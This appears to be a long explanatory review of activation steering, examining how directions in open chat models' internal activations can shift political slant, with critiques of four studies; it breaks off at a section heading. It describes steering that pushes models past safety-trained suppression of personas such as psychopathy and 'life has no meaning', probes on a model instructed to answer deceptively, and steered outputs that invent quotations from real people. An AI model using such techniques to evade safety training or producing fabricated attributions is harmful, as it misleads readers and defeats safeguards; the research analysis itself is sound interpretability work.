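# Steering Language Models Toward Political Leaning and Depressive Language Through Their Internal Representations

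## What does it mean to steer a language model from the inside?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers the model computes while producing each word. The weights, which are the parameters learned in training, stay the same, and the prompt can too. Researchers have applied the technique to sentiment, toxicity, refusal and personality traits. Political leaning and the language typical of clinical depression are harder targets. Depressive language is a property of text, so producing it does not mean the model is ill or imply anything about the user's health.

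Some authors use "steering" for any instruction that changes a model's behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it only for edits to activations during generation, which distinguishes steering from prompting.

### From text to activations

A chat model is usually a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, the model computes these probabilities, the software around it picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

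Within one run, the first step replaces each token with a list of numbers, several hundred in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "bank" can pick up something from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from the running list of numbers and add their result back to it. That running list is the residual stream, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes its update as one equation:

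h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and the layer's two parts each add one of the Δ terms. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. This list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the difference between two such points is a direction.

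The additive design makes the residual stream convenient to edit. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. A vector added after layer 13 therefore reaches layer 14 and every later layer, combined with what the model computed itself. Some methods edit individual attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention part) or intervene at every layer, but the basic method only needs to edit the residual stream at one layer.

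### The basic recipe

The researcher starts by collecting contrastive pairs, matched texts that differ in the target property and as little as possible in anything else. For political leaning, a pair might be one sentence for rent control and one against it, of similar length and tone. The model then processes every text, and the researcher records the activation at a given layer, often at the last token. Averaging the activations over the left-leaning texts, averaging them over the right-leaning texts and subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference-in-means vector v:

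v = mean(activations, left pole) − mean(activations, right pole)

A pole is one end of a two-sided concept. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of texts share, including topic and grammar if the pairs are well matched. It also removes a large offset from zero that activations have in common. The average over a single set of texts is roughly the concept plus this offset, and the offset can dominate. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) shows this in GPT-2 XL, an older open model. The words that best matched the plain averages over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories were the same for all three genres, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting an average over general text, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted" and "mystical". This method subtracts general text instead of an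 opposite pole, so it is useful for concepts that have no obvious opposite.

The next choice is which layer to edit, and middle layers tend to work best. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 because a probe (a simple classifier on activations) was most accurate around there and because the edit could still affect the remaining half of the network.

The last step is generation with the edit in place. At the chosen layer, the software replaces each activation z with

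z′ = z + βv

where β is the steering strength. A positive β pushes toward the left pole and a negative β toward the right. The same recipe with β = 0 makes a useful control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* pairs that control with a decoding rule that always takes the most probable token, so that chance plays no part in the comparison.

A toy model with activations of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the left-pole texts average (2, 1) and the right-pole texts average (0, 1). Then v = (2, 0). The second number is the same in both averages, so adding v doesn't change it. If the model's current activation as it writes is z = (0.5, 3) and β = 0.5, the edit gives (0.5, 3) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 3), which moves the first number closer to the left-pole average. With β = −0.5 the result is (−0.5, 3). With β = 10 it is (20.5, 3), far from any activation that either set of texts produced.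 Later layers were not trained on inputs like that, so the output usually degenerates into repetition or incoherence. In a real model v has thousands of entries, few of them zero, and nobody can tell by looking which part of it represents political leaning.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, toward several personas and recorded the probability of a persona-matching yes or no. The probability followed an S-curve as steering strength rose. They attribute this to each unit of strength adding a constant amount to the log-odds of the behaviour. If so, a push that takes an answer from 50 percent to 88 percent takes a rare answer from 2 percent to only about 13 percent. A behaviour that training has made rare therefore needs a larger push,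 which brings the model closer to the range where text quality fails. At very large strengths the probability stopped following this curve, and one small model they tried, phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear effect.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists several alternatives to addition. Some rules scale or rotate activations. Others use conceptors, which are matrices that keep the directions in which a concept's activations vary strongly and weaken the rest.

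### The 2023 papers

This form of the method dates from two 2023 papers. Earlier work had found steering vectors by optimisation, one vector at a time. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that subtraction was enough. Their method, activation addition, took the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", multiplied it by a coefficient and added the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. At its best layer in GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings put wedding words into more than 90 percent of completions, against about 2 percent without it. Because a vector from a single pair also reflects the particular wording of its prompts, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds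 of pairs. Each pair repeated a multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and they added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt. They tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. In the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the probability barely changed, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added. Larger multipliers made free-form answers visibly worse, so they kept the range small.

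### Reading a property and controlling it

Steering began alongside an older practice of reading properties out of activations without changing them. The standard tool for this is a probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations. To build one, a researcher labels texts (by the speaker's party, for example), records the activations and fits the classifier to predict the labels. In the toy model, a probe could be as simple as "left if the first number exceeds 1", which would classify (0.5, 3) as right and the edited (1.5, 3) as left.

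The usual measure of such a score is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, if two left-leaning texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right-leaning texts score 0.6 and 0.1, the left-leaning text scores higher in three of the four possible left-right pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

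In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They also caution researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from finding it. A model can carry information that it doesn't use to predict the next word. A probe for party could also score well simply because the text mentions a topic or region that correlates with party.

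Experiments show that the information a probe can read from a model's representation can differ from the information that affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the representation that covered the objects between images changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those parts. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from them, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

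Testing whether a model uses a direction requires intervening on it. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction. With u as v rescaled to length 1, the edit is z′ = z − (z·u)u, and in the toy model (0.5, 3) becomes (0, 3). If the model's behaviour changes, the direction mattered. Ablation does not always make an activation neutral. In the toy model, the right-pole average is 0 on the first axis and the midpoint between the poles is 1, so ablating the political direction leaves the activation looking right-leaning.

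Researchers who want something finer than a single direction use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. For any given text, nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers can remove a single feature by subtracting its term from the sum.

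In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features to analyze a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The output remained a valid "true" or "false" throughout.

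Removing the features found only on the probe's list changed the probe's reading the most, about five times as much as removing the shared features, even though removing the shared features flipped many more answers. We can't infer numbers for politics or depression from one model on one true-or-false task, but the result shows how a steering experiment can mislead researchers. If they steer a model and then check the result with a probe on the activations, the probe may register a large shift while the text stays the same, so the evidence has to come from the text.

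Steering is an intervention, and Turner and colleagues take its success as evidence that models use the features in question, at least in the contexts they examined. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy, but it does not prove that models use those features in ordinary operation. Pushing a model's activations along a direction may change the output even if the unedited model's activations seldom move that way.

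### Prompts, fine-tuning and access

Steering changes a model's internal representations, whereas a prompt changes its input and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, changes its weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little compute to apply, but can be unreliable. Panickssery and colleagues report that producing one vector takes under five minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for fine-tuning with 1,000 examples. Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill, and they concede that it is less convenient than prompting because the user must choose a layer and a strength. However, the strength can be adjusted gradually, while a word is either in a prompt or not.

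Prompting and steering can also be combined. In the larger Llama 2 model, a system prompt asking for corrigible answers raised that behaviour's score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised it to 0.93. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt supply evidence for a way of behaving, while steering shifts the starting odds, and that the two effects add up in log-odds. Their fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data. Their account implies that a model already near the tipping point can switch behaviour abruptly after a small change in the examples or the steering.

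Steering differs most sharply from prompting in who can do it. Steering software has to read and alter activations while the model runs. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can do that, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) names two free libraries for doing so. The provider of a closed model holds the weights and can steer it, but a customer who only sends and receives text cannot. Turner and colleagues noted that commercial interfaces generally did not expose activations.

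### Two difficult targets

Sentiment was a natural first test for steering because few readers would disagree about whether a film review is favourable. Turner and colleagues steered models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment and scored the results with an existing classifier. Political leaning and depressive language have no agreed standard for scoring, and researchers measure each in several ways that may give different results.

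The most familiar way to measure political leaning is a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test presents 62 propositions, offers four grades of agreement with no neutral option, and places the answers on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). It is quick to administer to a chat model, but the answers a model selects may differ from what it writes in an essay. A second method uses legislators' voting records. Political scientists convert roll-call votes into a score for each member of the US Congress, and researchers can check whether a model's activations or generated text correspond to those scores. The votes are public, but the scale is American and limited to issues that came up for a vote. A third method uses a text classifier to score passages as left or right. It can score free writing directly, but it inherits the judgments and blind spots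 of whoever labelled its training data.

For depressive language, the clinical instrument is the PHQ-9, a widely used questionnaire that asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had each of nine problems: little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feelings of failure, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. A model has no sleep or appetite to report, so its answers describe only the kind of text it produces. The other main source is posts from online depression forums, which researchers compare with posts from elsewhere. The forums provide many examples of people's own words, but they also contain forum customs, talk of medication and replies from well-wishers. A difference-in-means vector will include all of these unless the comparison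 texts match on them.

Political leaning and depressive language each have many facets, but the basic method produces a single direction for each. Someone can favour both low taxes and liberal drug laws, and a vector built from text pairs mostly about taxes may have little effect on a text about drugs. Two people can have the same PHQ-9 total with quite different symptoms, as when one is sleepless and exhausted and the other is convinced they are worthless. Averaging over texts that express these different symptoms gives a blend that may not resemble either kind of text.

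The definitions of political leaning and depressive language are also open to dispute. Where the political centre lies is a political question, so which setting of β counts as "neutral" depends on who defined the scale. Depression is defined clinically, and a score on a passage of text is not a diagnosis. It is also unclear what the opposite of depressive language is. It could be ordinary text, cheerful text or the writing of someone who has recovered, and each choice would produce a different v.

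Developers commonly use safety training to teach chat models to avoid taking sides on contested political questions and to answer expressions of despair with support. Bigelow and colleagues describe the persona "believes life has no meaning" as one of a set of behaviours that such training suppresses. They report that models respond regularly to steering at strengths up to 1.5 in either direction for that persona and for moral nihilism, and up to 3 for psychopathy and similar traits. Suppression also makes the effects of steering harder to measure. A refusal to discuss abortion counts as neither left nor right, and a crude classifier can label a sympathetic reply depressive because it contains many words like "hopeless" and "therapy".

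Training a model to suppress a behaviour does not necessarily erase its internal representation of that behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors from the Llama 2 base model, which had no chat or safety training, and added them to the chat version. The vectors still steered the chat model's behaviour, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. The two versions apparently represent the tested behaviours similarly in those middle layers.

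## Can a direction inside the model change its politics?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 found directions in open chat models that track political leaning, and all four report that steering the models along them changed the output. The studies used different methods to find the directions and measure the results, so some provide much more evidence about control than others.

### From roll-call votes to steered essays

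Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, measured political position with DW-NOMINATE. Political scientists compute this score from records of whether each member of the US Congress voted yea, voted nay or abstained on each bill. The statistical model behind it assigns each lawmaker a position and assumes that lawmakers tend to vote for whichever outcome, passage or defeat, is closer to them. Political scientists fit the model by finding the positions that make the recorded votes most likely. Lawmakers who usually vote together end up close together, and nobody has to label any bill as liberal or conservative. Political scientists usually read the first dimension, which runs from −1 to 1, as a scale from most liberal to most conservative.

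Kim and colleagues used the scores of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), including the president. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b (a fine-tuned version of Llama 2) to generate a statement by each politician, and they started each reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". Each of these chat models has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For each head, they fitted a probe that predicts a politician's score from a weighted sum of the head's activations. They fitted the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half and then swapped the halves.

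They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The best single head reached about 0.85 in each model, and averaging the 32 best heads gave between 0.86 and 0.89. When the scores were shuffled at random among the politicians, the best probes reached only about 0.15. Small neural networks, which can fit curves, did about as well as the weighted sums, so a straight direction seems to capture most of the information these heads hold about the score.

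The prompts contained little besides a name, so the probes could have picked up memorised facts about famous politicians. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 American news outlets. The results correlated with left-right ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media at 0.80 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. This shows that politicians and outlets share a scale inside the model, but it does not rule out memorised reputations, because outlets have those too. The scale also partly reflects American politics. For 411 political parties around the world, the correlation in Llama was 0.53. It was above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia but weak or negative in some other countries.

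Steering is a better test, because an essay on gun control need not name anyone. Kim and colleagues used the probe weights themselves as the steering direction. At each chosen head, and for every token, they replaced the activation x with

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the head's vector of probe weights, σ is an estimate of how much the head's activations normally vary, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward the conservative pole. They tried seven strengths from −30 to 30 on between 16 and 96 heads, and asked for statements on nine issues. That produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads.

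OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every essay on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. To check its ratings, Kim and colleagues asked ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) to rate 21 of the Llama essays. The agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the ten people's average ratings was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This is a good result, but the sample was small and covered only one of the three models.

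Editing 64 or more heads produced a correlation between steering strength and rated slant of 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that steering strength accounts for roughly a third or slightly more of the variation in the ranking of essays in Llama, and about 15 percent in the other two. Some of the remaining variation comes from the issues, which differ in slant before any steering. Immigration and abortion responded most, and free speech and trust in science least, although the correlation was positive for all nine issues. Changing the steering strength should therefore shift slant on average, but it won't reliably give a particular essay a particular slant.

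GPT-4o rated the average unsteered essay from each of the three models as left of centre. On a separate set of unsteered essays, the probes' average reading was slightly to the right of zero in every model, from 0.05 in Vicuna and Llama to 0.14 in Mistral. The two sets used different prompts, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason not to treat a probe's zero as the political centre.

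Kim and colleagues also compared edits at different depths in the Llama model. Edits before layer 22 had a clear effect, with a correlation of 0.54, while edits from layer 22 onward had none (−0.02). Some heads in those later layers still predicted the politicians' scores almost as well as the best ones, so heads that predict political leaning do not necessarily control it.

In the sample essays, a statement on immigration written at a strength of −20 refers to "systemic injustices and inequalities". At 20, the model writes in favor of merit-based immigration and against "socialism or globalism". The essay on same-sex marriage at 20 contradicts itself. It first affirms that everyone should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, then defines marriage as between a man and a woman. A rater would still reasonably call it more conservative than the unsteered essay. Beyond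 a strength of 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40 percent of the responses coherent in all three models.

Steering also worked on events that happened after the Llama model's training data ends. Kim and colleagues gave the model neutral facts about a 2024 law on nuclear energy and a 2023 strike by car workers, and found correlations of 0.48 and 0.47 between steering strength and the text's political slant. The model supported the nuclear law whether it was steered left or right, but for different reasons. The left-steered text praised the law's benefits for the climate and marginalised communities, while the right-steered text stressed independence from Russian and Chinese fuel. A questionnaire that records only agreement or disagreement would not have captured this difference.

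### A questionnaire in several languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. They first tested seven unsteered models from three families in 14 languages. They presented each proposition with 11 wordings of the surrounding question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", and left the proposition itself unchanged.

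Larger models were further toward the libertarian left, and English usually produced some of the strongest results in that direction. Llama-3.1-8B was fairly close to the centre, and the 70B version was clearly to its left. Some languages did not follow the pattern. In Turkish, the smaller model in Cohere's Aya-Expanse family was in the authoritarian-right quadrant, and the larger one only moved closer to the centre. Of the 91 possible language pairs, 53 differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis in the larger Aya model, compared with 19 and 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The same model can therefore have different political starting points depending on the language of the question, and a steering vector has to work from each of them.

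The steering experiment was much narrower, covering one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and five languages. Gurgurov and colleagues trained probes on every attention head using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, but used the probes only to choose which 256 heads to edit. For the direction at each head, they used a difference-in-means vector, rescaled to length 1, instead of the probe weights because earlier work on truthfulness had found it more effective for steering.

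In English, the answers moved toward the intended side under all 11 wordings. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. They describe the effect as working "reliably", but they show the shifts as plots of positions on the compass without giving their size, so it is hard to compare languages or tell how far that description holds. They do count refusals and irrelevant answers under steering, and the table shows the average number at a steering strength of 25.

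| Language | No steering | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The caption calls these figures counts, although the text treats a similar table as percentages. If they are counts, steering in the liberal direction in Turkish left more than half of the questionnaire without usable answers. If they are percentages, it was about a third. Either way, the steered position in Turkish is based on fewer answers than the unsteered one, so part of the apparent shift may come from which questions dropped out. At a strength of 30, the Romanian figure was above 34 in both directions. The English results don't have this problem.

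The choice of heads raises another doubt. The most accurate probe was at layer 30 of 32, and most of the other accurate ones were also in the last few layers, where Kim and colleagues found that edits to Llama 2 had no effect. Gurgurov and colleagues edited a quarter of all heads at once, so their result doesn't show which heads caused the effect. The newer model may differ from Llama 2, or the effect may come mainly from the edited heads in earlier layers.

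### Can the political dimensions be separated?

Steering a model along one liberal-conservative direction moves its answers on a chart with two axes, so that direction may combine several kinds of politics. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They point to France's National Front, which people commonly describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. Texts about such a party could lead a model to associate left-wing ideas with right-wing ones.

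Hu and colleagues took four dimensions from an online political quiz called Eight Values: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global cooperation or the nation), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). The first pole in each pair counts as left. For each of 970 news headlines, GPT-4o wrote statements from the left and right poles of the relevant dimension, about 10,000 in all. The researchers then computed separate vectors for each dimension in eight models with one to eight billion parameters.

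Hu and colleagues compared three ways of finding a vector. The first takes the difference in means, and the second uses the weights of a probe. The third, RepE (representation engineering), subtracts the activations within each pair of statements and takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. To see whether two vectors are distinct, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

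At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the RepE vector for economic equality (a left pole) had a similarity of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority (a right pole). Adding the equality vector at that layer would therefore push the model almost as much toward authority as toward equality. At layer 28 the similarity was −0.17, so the two vectors were nearly independent.

Hu and colleagues applied the same method at both layers, so the difference between the layers comes from the model's representation rather than from the method they credit with separating the concepts. A principal component captures whatever varies most, which in an early layer could be style or sentence structure. The later figure has limited relevance to steering because they edited layers 15 to 25, before the layer where they report the clean separation. They also did not measure whether steering along the economic vector changes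 answers about civil liberties, which a user who wants to change only one of the two would need to know.

The evidence that the dimensions can be read separately is better. In Llama 3 8B, the difference-in-means vector at its best layer correctly classified 97 percent of economic test statements and 98 percent of diplomatic ones, against 87 percent for each of the other two dimensions. Probes were more accurate, at 92 to 99 percent. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test statements from the same lists of keywords, which probably makes them easier to classify than statements people write themselves. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested on statements based on the Eight Values quiz and on a bias-rating exercise from AllSides, a media-rating company. A probe trained on a single left-right axis lost accuracy on these, while the four separate probes remained accurate.

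Hu and colleagues show one example of steering a whole answer, in which they asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model summarised both sides. With a left push, it disputed the legitimacy of inheritance on the grounds that it does not reflect "one's personal effort or value to society". A right push of 1.5 produced a muddled paragraph in favour of inheritance, 2 produced a fluent endorsement, and 2.5 produced text such as "believe that support strongly believe that think". The usable range was very narrow, at least for this question. The strength of the left push is uncertain because the preprint gives it as 2 and the AAAI conference version gives 1.5 for the same text.

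Another example shows that a push can succeed at an intermediate layer, such as layer 25, without changing the answer. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether raising taxes on the rich to help the poor has a positive or negative effect on society. Using a technique called the logit lens, they converted each layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. Under a push to the right, "negative" became a leading candidate, but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of an answer calling the question subjective. They take this as a sign that a model's stated opinion can differ from its internal state. Healthcare was one topic where the push failed altogether, perhaps because the headlines were mostly American and the vectors reflected American assumptions about health insurance.

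### A direction learned from tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, makes the strongest claim of the four, that partisan bias is "a learned geometric feature that can be precisely located and steered". She used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. She argues that tweets are better training material than voting scores because votes don't show how partisans talk.

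When Tam gave the model one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. She then recorded the activations at the last token of every tweet and trained a probe at each of the 32 layers. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and rose only slightly after that. She chose to edit layer 18, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for the edit to affect the text. The probe's AUC there was 0.945. Under cross-validation it was 0.935, which is more reliable because each probe was tested on tweets it was not trained on.

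The gap between an accuracy of 64.4 percent and an AUC of 0.945 is smaller than it looks, because the two measures are on different scales. If each party's scores formed a bell curve of the same width, and the parties had equal numbers of tweets, the probe's figures would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 83 to 87 percent, which is still about 20 points higher. Tam attributes this gap to the model encoding more about party than its answers show. She adds that many tweets contain no partisan signal, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual wishes for a happy Festivus, and that these lower accuracy without affecting the probe. But they would lower the probe's AUC too, since AUC falls when tweets from the two parties get similar scores.

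Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from a very large number of labelled tweets, and it may have learned to recognise individual authors. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping all of a senator's tweets in the same fold. If the same senator's tweets were in both the training and the test data, the probe could infer the party from a favourite slogan or home state. These advantages could explain some of the difference between 64 and 85 percent, and the rest could be partisan information that the model has but doesn't put into its answer.

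Tam also computed the difference-in-means vector at layer 18, which reached an AUC of only 0.715. It scored this low because the two directions treat variation unrelated to party differently. Suppose an activation has two numbers. A tweet's topic adds the same amount, between −3 and 3, to both. Party adds 1 to the first number for Republican authors and subtracts 1 for Democrats. If both parties tweet about the same topics, the average activations are (1, 0) for Republicans and (−1, 0) for Democrats, so the difference-in-means vector uses only the first number.

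That direction is a poor classifier. A Republican tweet with a topic value of −3 gives (−2, −3), and a Democratic tweet with a topic value of 3 gives (2, 3). Judged by the first number, the Democratic tweet looks more Republican. A trained probe can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the topic and leaves exactly 1 for every Republican tweet and −1 for every Democratic one. For two classes with the same bell-shaped spread, the best direction is

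w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D)

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse corrects for variation that the classes share. The difference in means makes no such correction.

The gap shows that the averages give a poor axis for identifying party. Tam takes it as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. This may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the probe's direction is also a single axis.

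The direction that best distinguishes the parties isn't necessarily the best one for steering. In the example, pushing along the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second, even though the parties don't differ on the second, so the edit would change the topic along with the party. Pushing along the difference in means would move a typical Democratic activation straight toward a typical Republican one. Tam steered along the probe's direction and did not compare it with the difference in means, so an AUC of 0.945 is not evidence that she chose the better direction for steering.

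### What the direction contains

Tam trained sparse autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features, to find out what the direction consists of. In her first attempt, more than 27,000 features were active for an average activation, too many for a sparse representation, so she switched to a design that allows only 64 at a time. At layer 18, the features kept most of the partisan signal: a probe on them reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations.

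She then looked at the ten features with the most weight in predicting party. Five corresponded to recognisable political themes. One of these responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from Republicans. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 tweets all came from Democrats. The other five features were harder to interpret. For example, one responded to heated language from either party, and its top 30 tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

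These themes suggest that the direction mixes political belief with the circumstances of the time. Which party attacks the administration depends on who is president, and the tweets span three presidencies. A direction that includes hostility to the government of 2022 will not necessarily push a model toward conservative economics. Tam acknowledges that her direction is whatever separates these tweets by party and may not match other ideas of political leaning. Kim and colleagues' direction has a different weakness, because it comes from prompts that contain names but no political text.

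### Some completions go the wrong way

In the steering experiment, Tam had the model complete 150 opening phrases on contested issues. She either ablated the direction or pushed the activation along it by 15 to 30 percent of the activation's size. The paper prints the results for five of the phrases, which are summarised here.

| Opening phrase | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
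| Medicare for All would | Harm patient care and doctors' autonomy | Give every American fair coverage | Be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Help workers but cost some jobs | Raise pay for 41 million workers | Cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Cause a public health crisis | Be reckless | Raise costs for people with existing illnesses |
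| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for democracy | A grave threat to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though adding seats is constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | The progressive wing and the working class | The radical left |

Steering works as intended in the rows on Medicare, the minimum wage and Sanders, but not in the other two. Repealing Obamacare, the health insurance law of 2010, was a Republican goal, yet the right-steered completion argues against repeal, as the left-steered one does. Tam classifies this as a change of register, because one completion relies on a politician and the other on medical associations. That describes the texts fairly, but the steering to the right still failed, because it produced an argument for the Democratic position.

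The Supreme Court row is worse, because both completions go against the intended direction. Adding seats to the court was a proposal from the left, but the left-steered completion condemns it. The right-steered one accuses Trump of a power grab and then argues that a court of 13 would be constitutional. That makes three of the ten steered completions in the table that go the wrong way. This count doesn't give a success rate, because Tam chose the five phrases as illustrations and gives no scores for the other 145. She writes that the interventions produced "systematic and predictable changes", but some of the changes in her table would have been hard to predict.

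The table also has no column for the unsteered model, so it doesn't show what the edits changed. A large edit in a random direction might also have produced a different completion, and the paper doesn't report testing one. Kim and colleagues' experiment addresses both problems better. It includes essays at zero strength, and the average slant moves one way with positive strengths and the other way with negative ones, which random disturbance would not produce. Their correlations support the claim that the edits influence the model's politics. Showing precise control would require evidence that a given strength reliably produces a given slant on a new topic, which none of the four studies provides.

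### Invented quotations

Tam's most worrying finding is that steered completions often attributed invented statements to real people. When she pushed the model to the right by the smallest amount she tried, it completed the phrase about Medicare for All with a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, warning of a tax increase of 20 to 30 percent. In the left-steered text on the Supreme Court, former President Obama called the idea a grave threat at a fundraiser. Tam could not trace these statements to anything the people had said. Across the 150 phrases, the model also attributed statements to the health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky and Senator Debbie Stabenow when pushed left, and to the doctors Marc Siegel and Paul Offit when pushed right.

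She calls these fabrications structured, meaning that the model chose real speakers from the intended political camp and attributed plausible statements to them. Brooks fits this description, but the invented Obama remark fits only partly, because the position attributed to him is not a left-wing one. Offit, a paediatrician known for defending vaccines, is an odd choice to represent the right.

It is also unclear how much the steering contributed to the fabrications. With the partisan direction removed, the model completed the phrase about the Supreme Court with an invented byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley, including a date and time. An unfinished phrase such as "Medicare for All would" resembles a headline, and a model that continues it as a news story will tend to supply names and quotations. Tam's results show that steered text can contain fabrications and that partisan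 steering influences who gets quoted, but without a count of fabrications in unsteered completions, they don't show that steering makes fabrication more common.

This still matters for anyone who plans to use such a method, because a rating of political slant would count the Brooks completion as a success. Kim and colleagues' scale, for example, measures how conservative a text sounds, and an invented quotation from a Republican sounds conservative.

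### Prompts without politics

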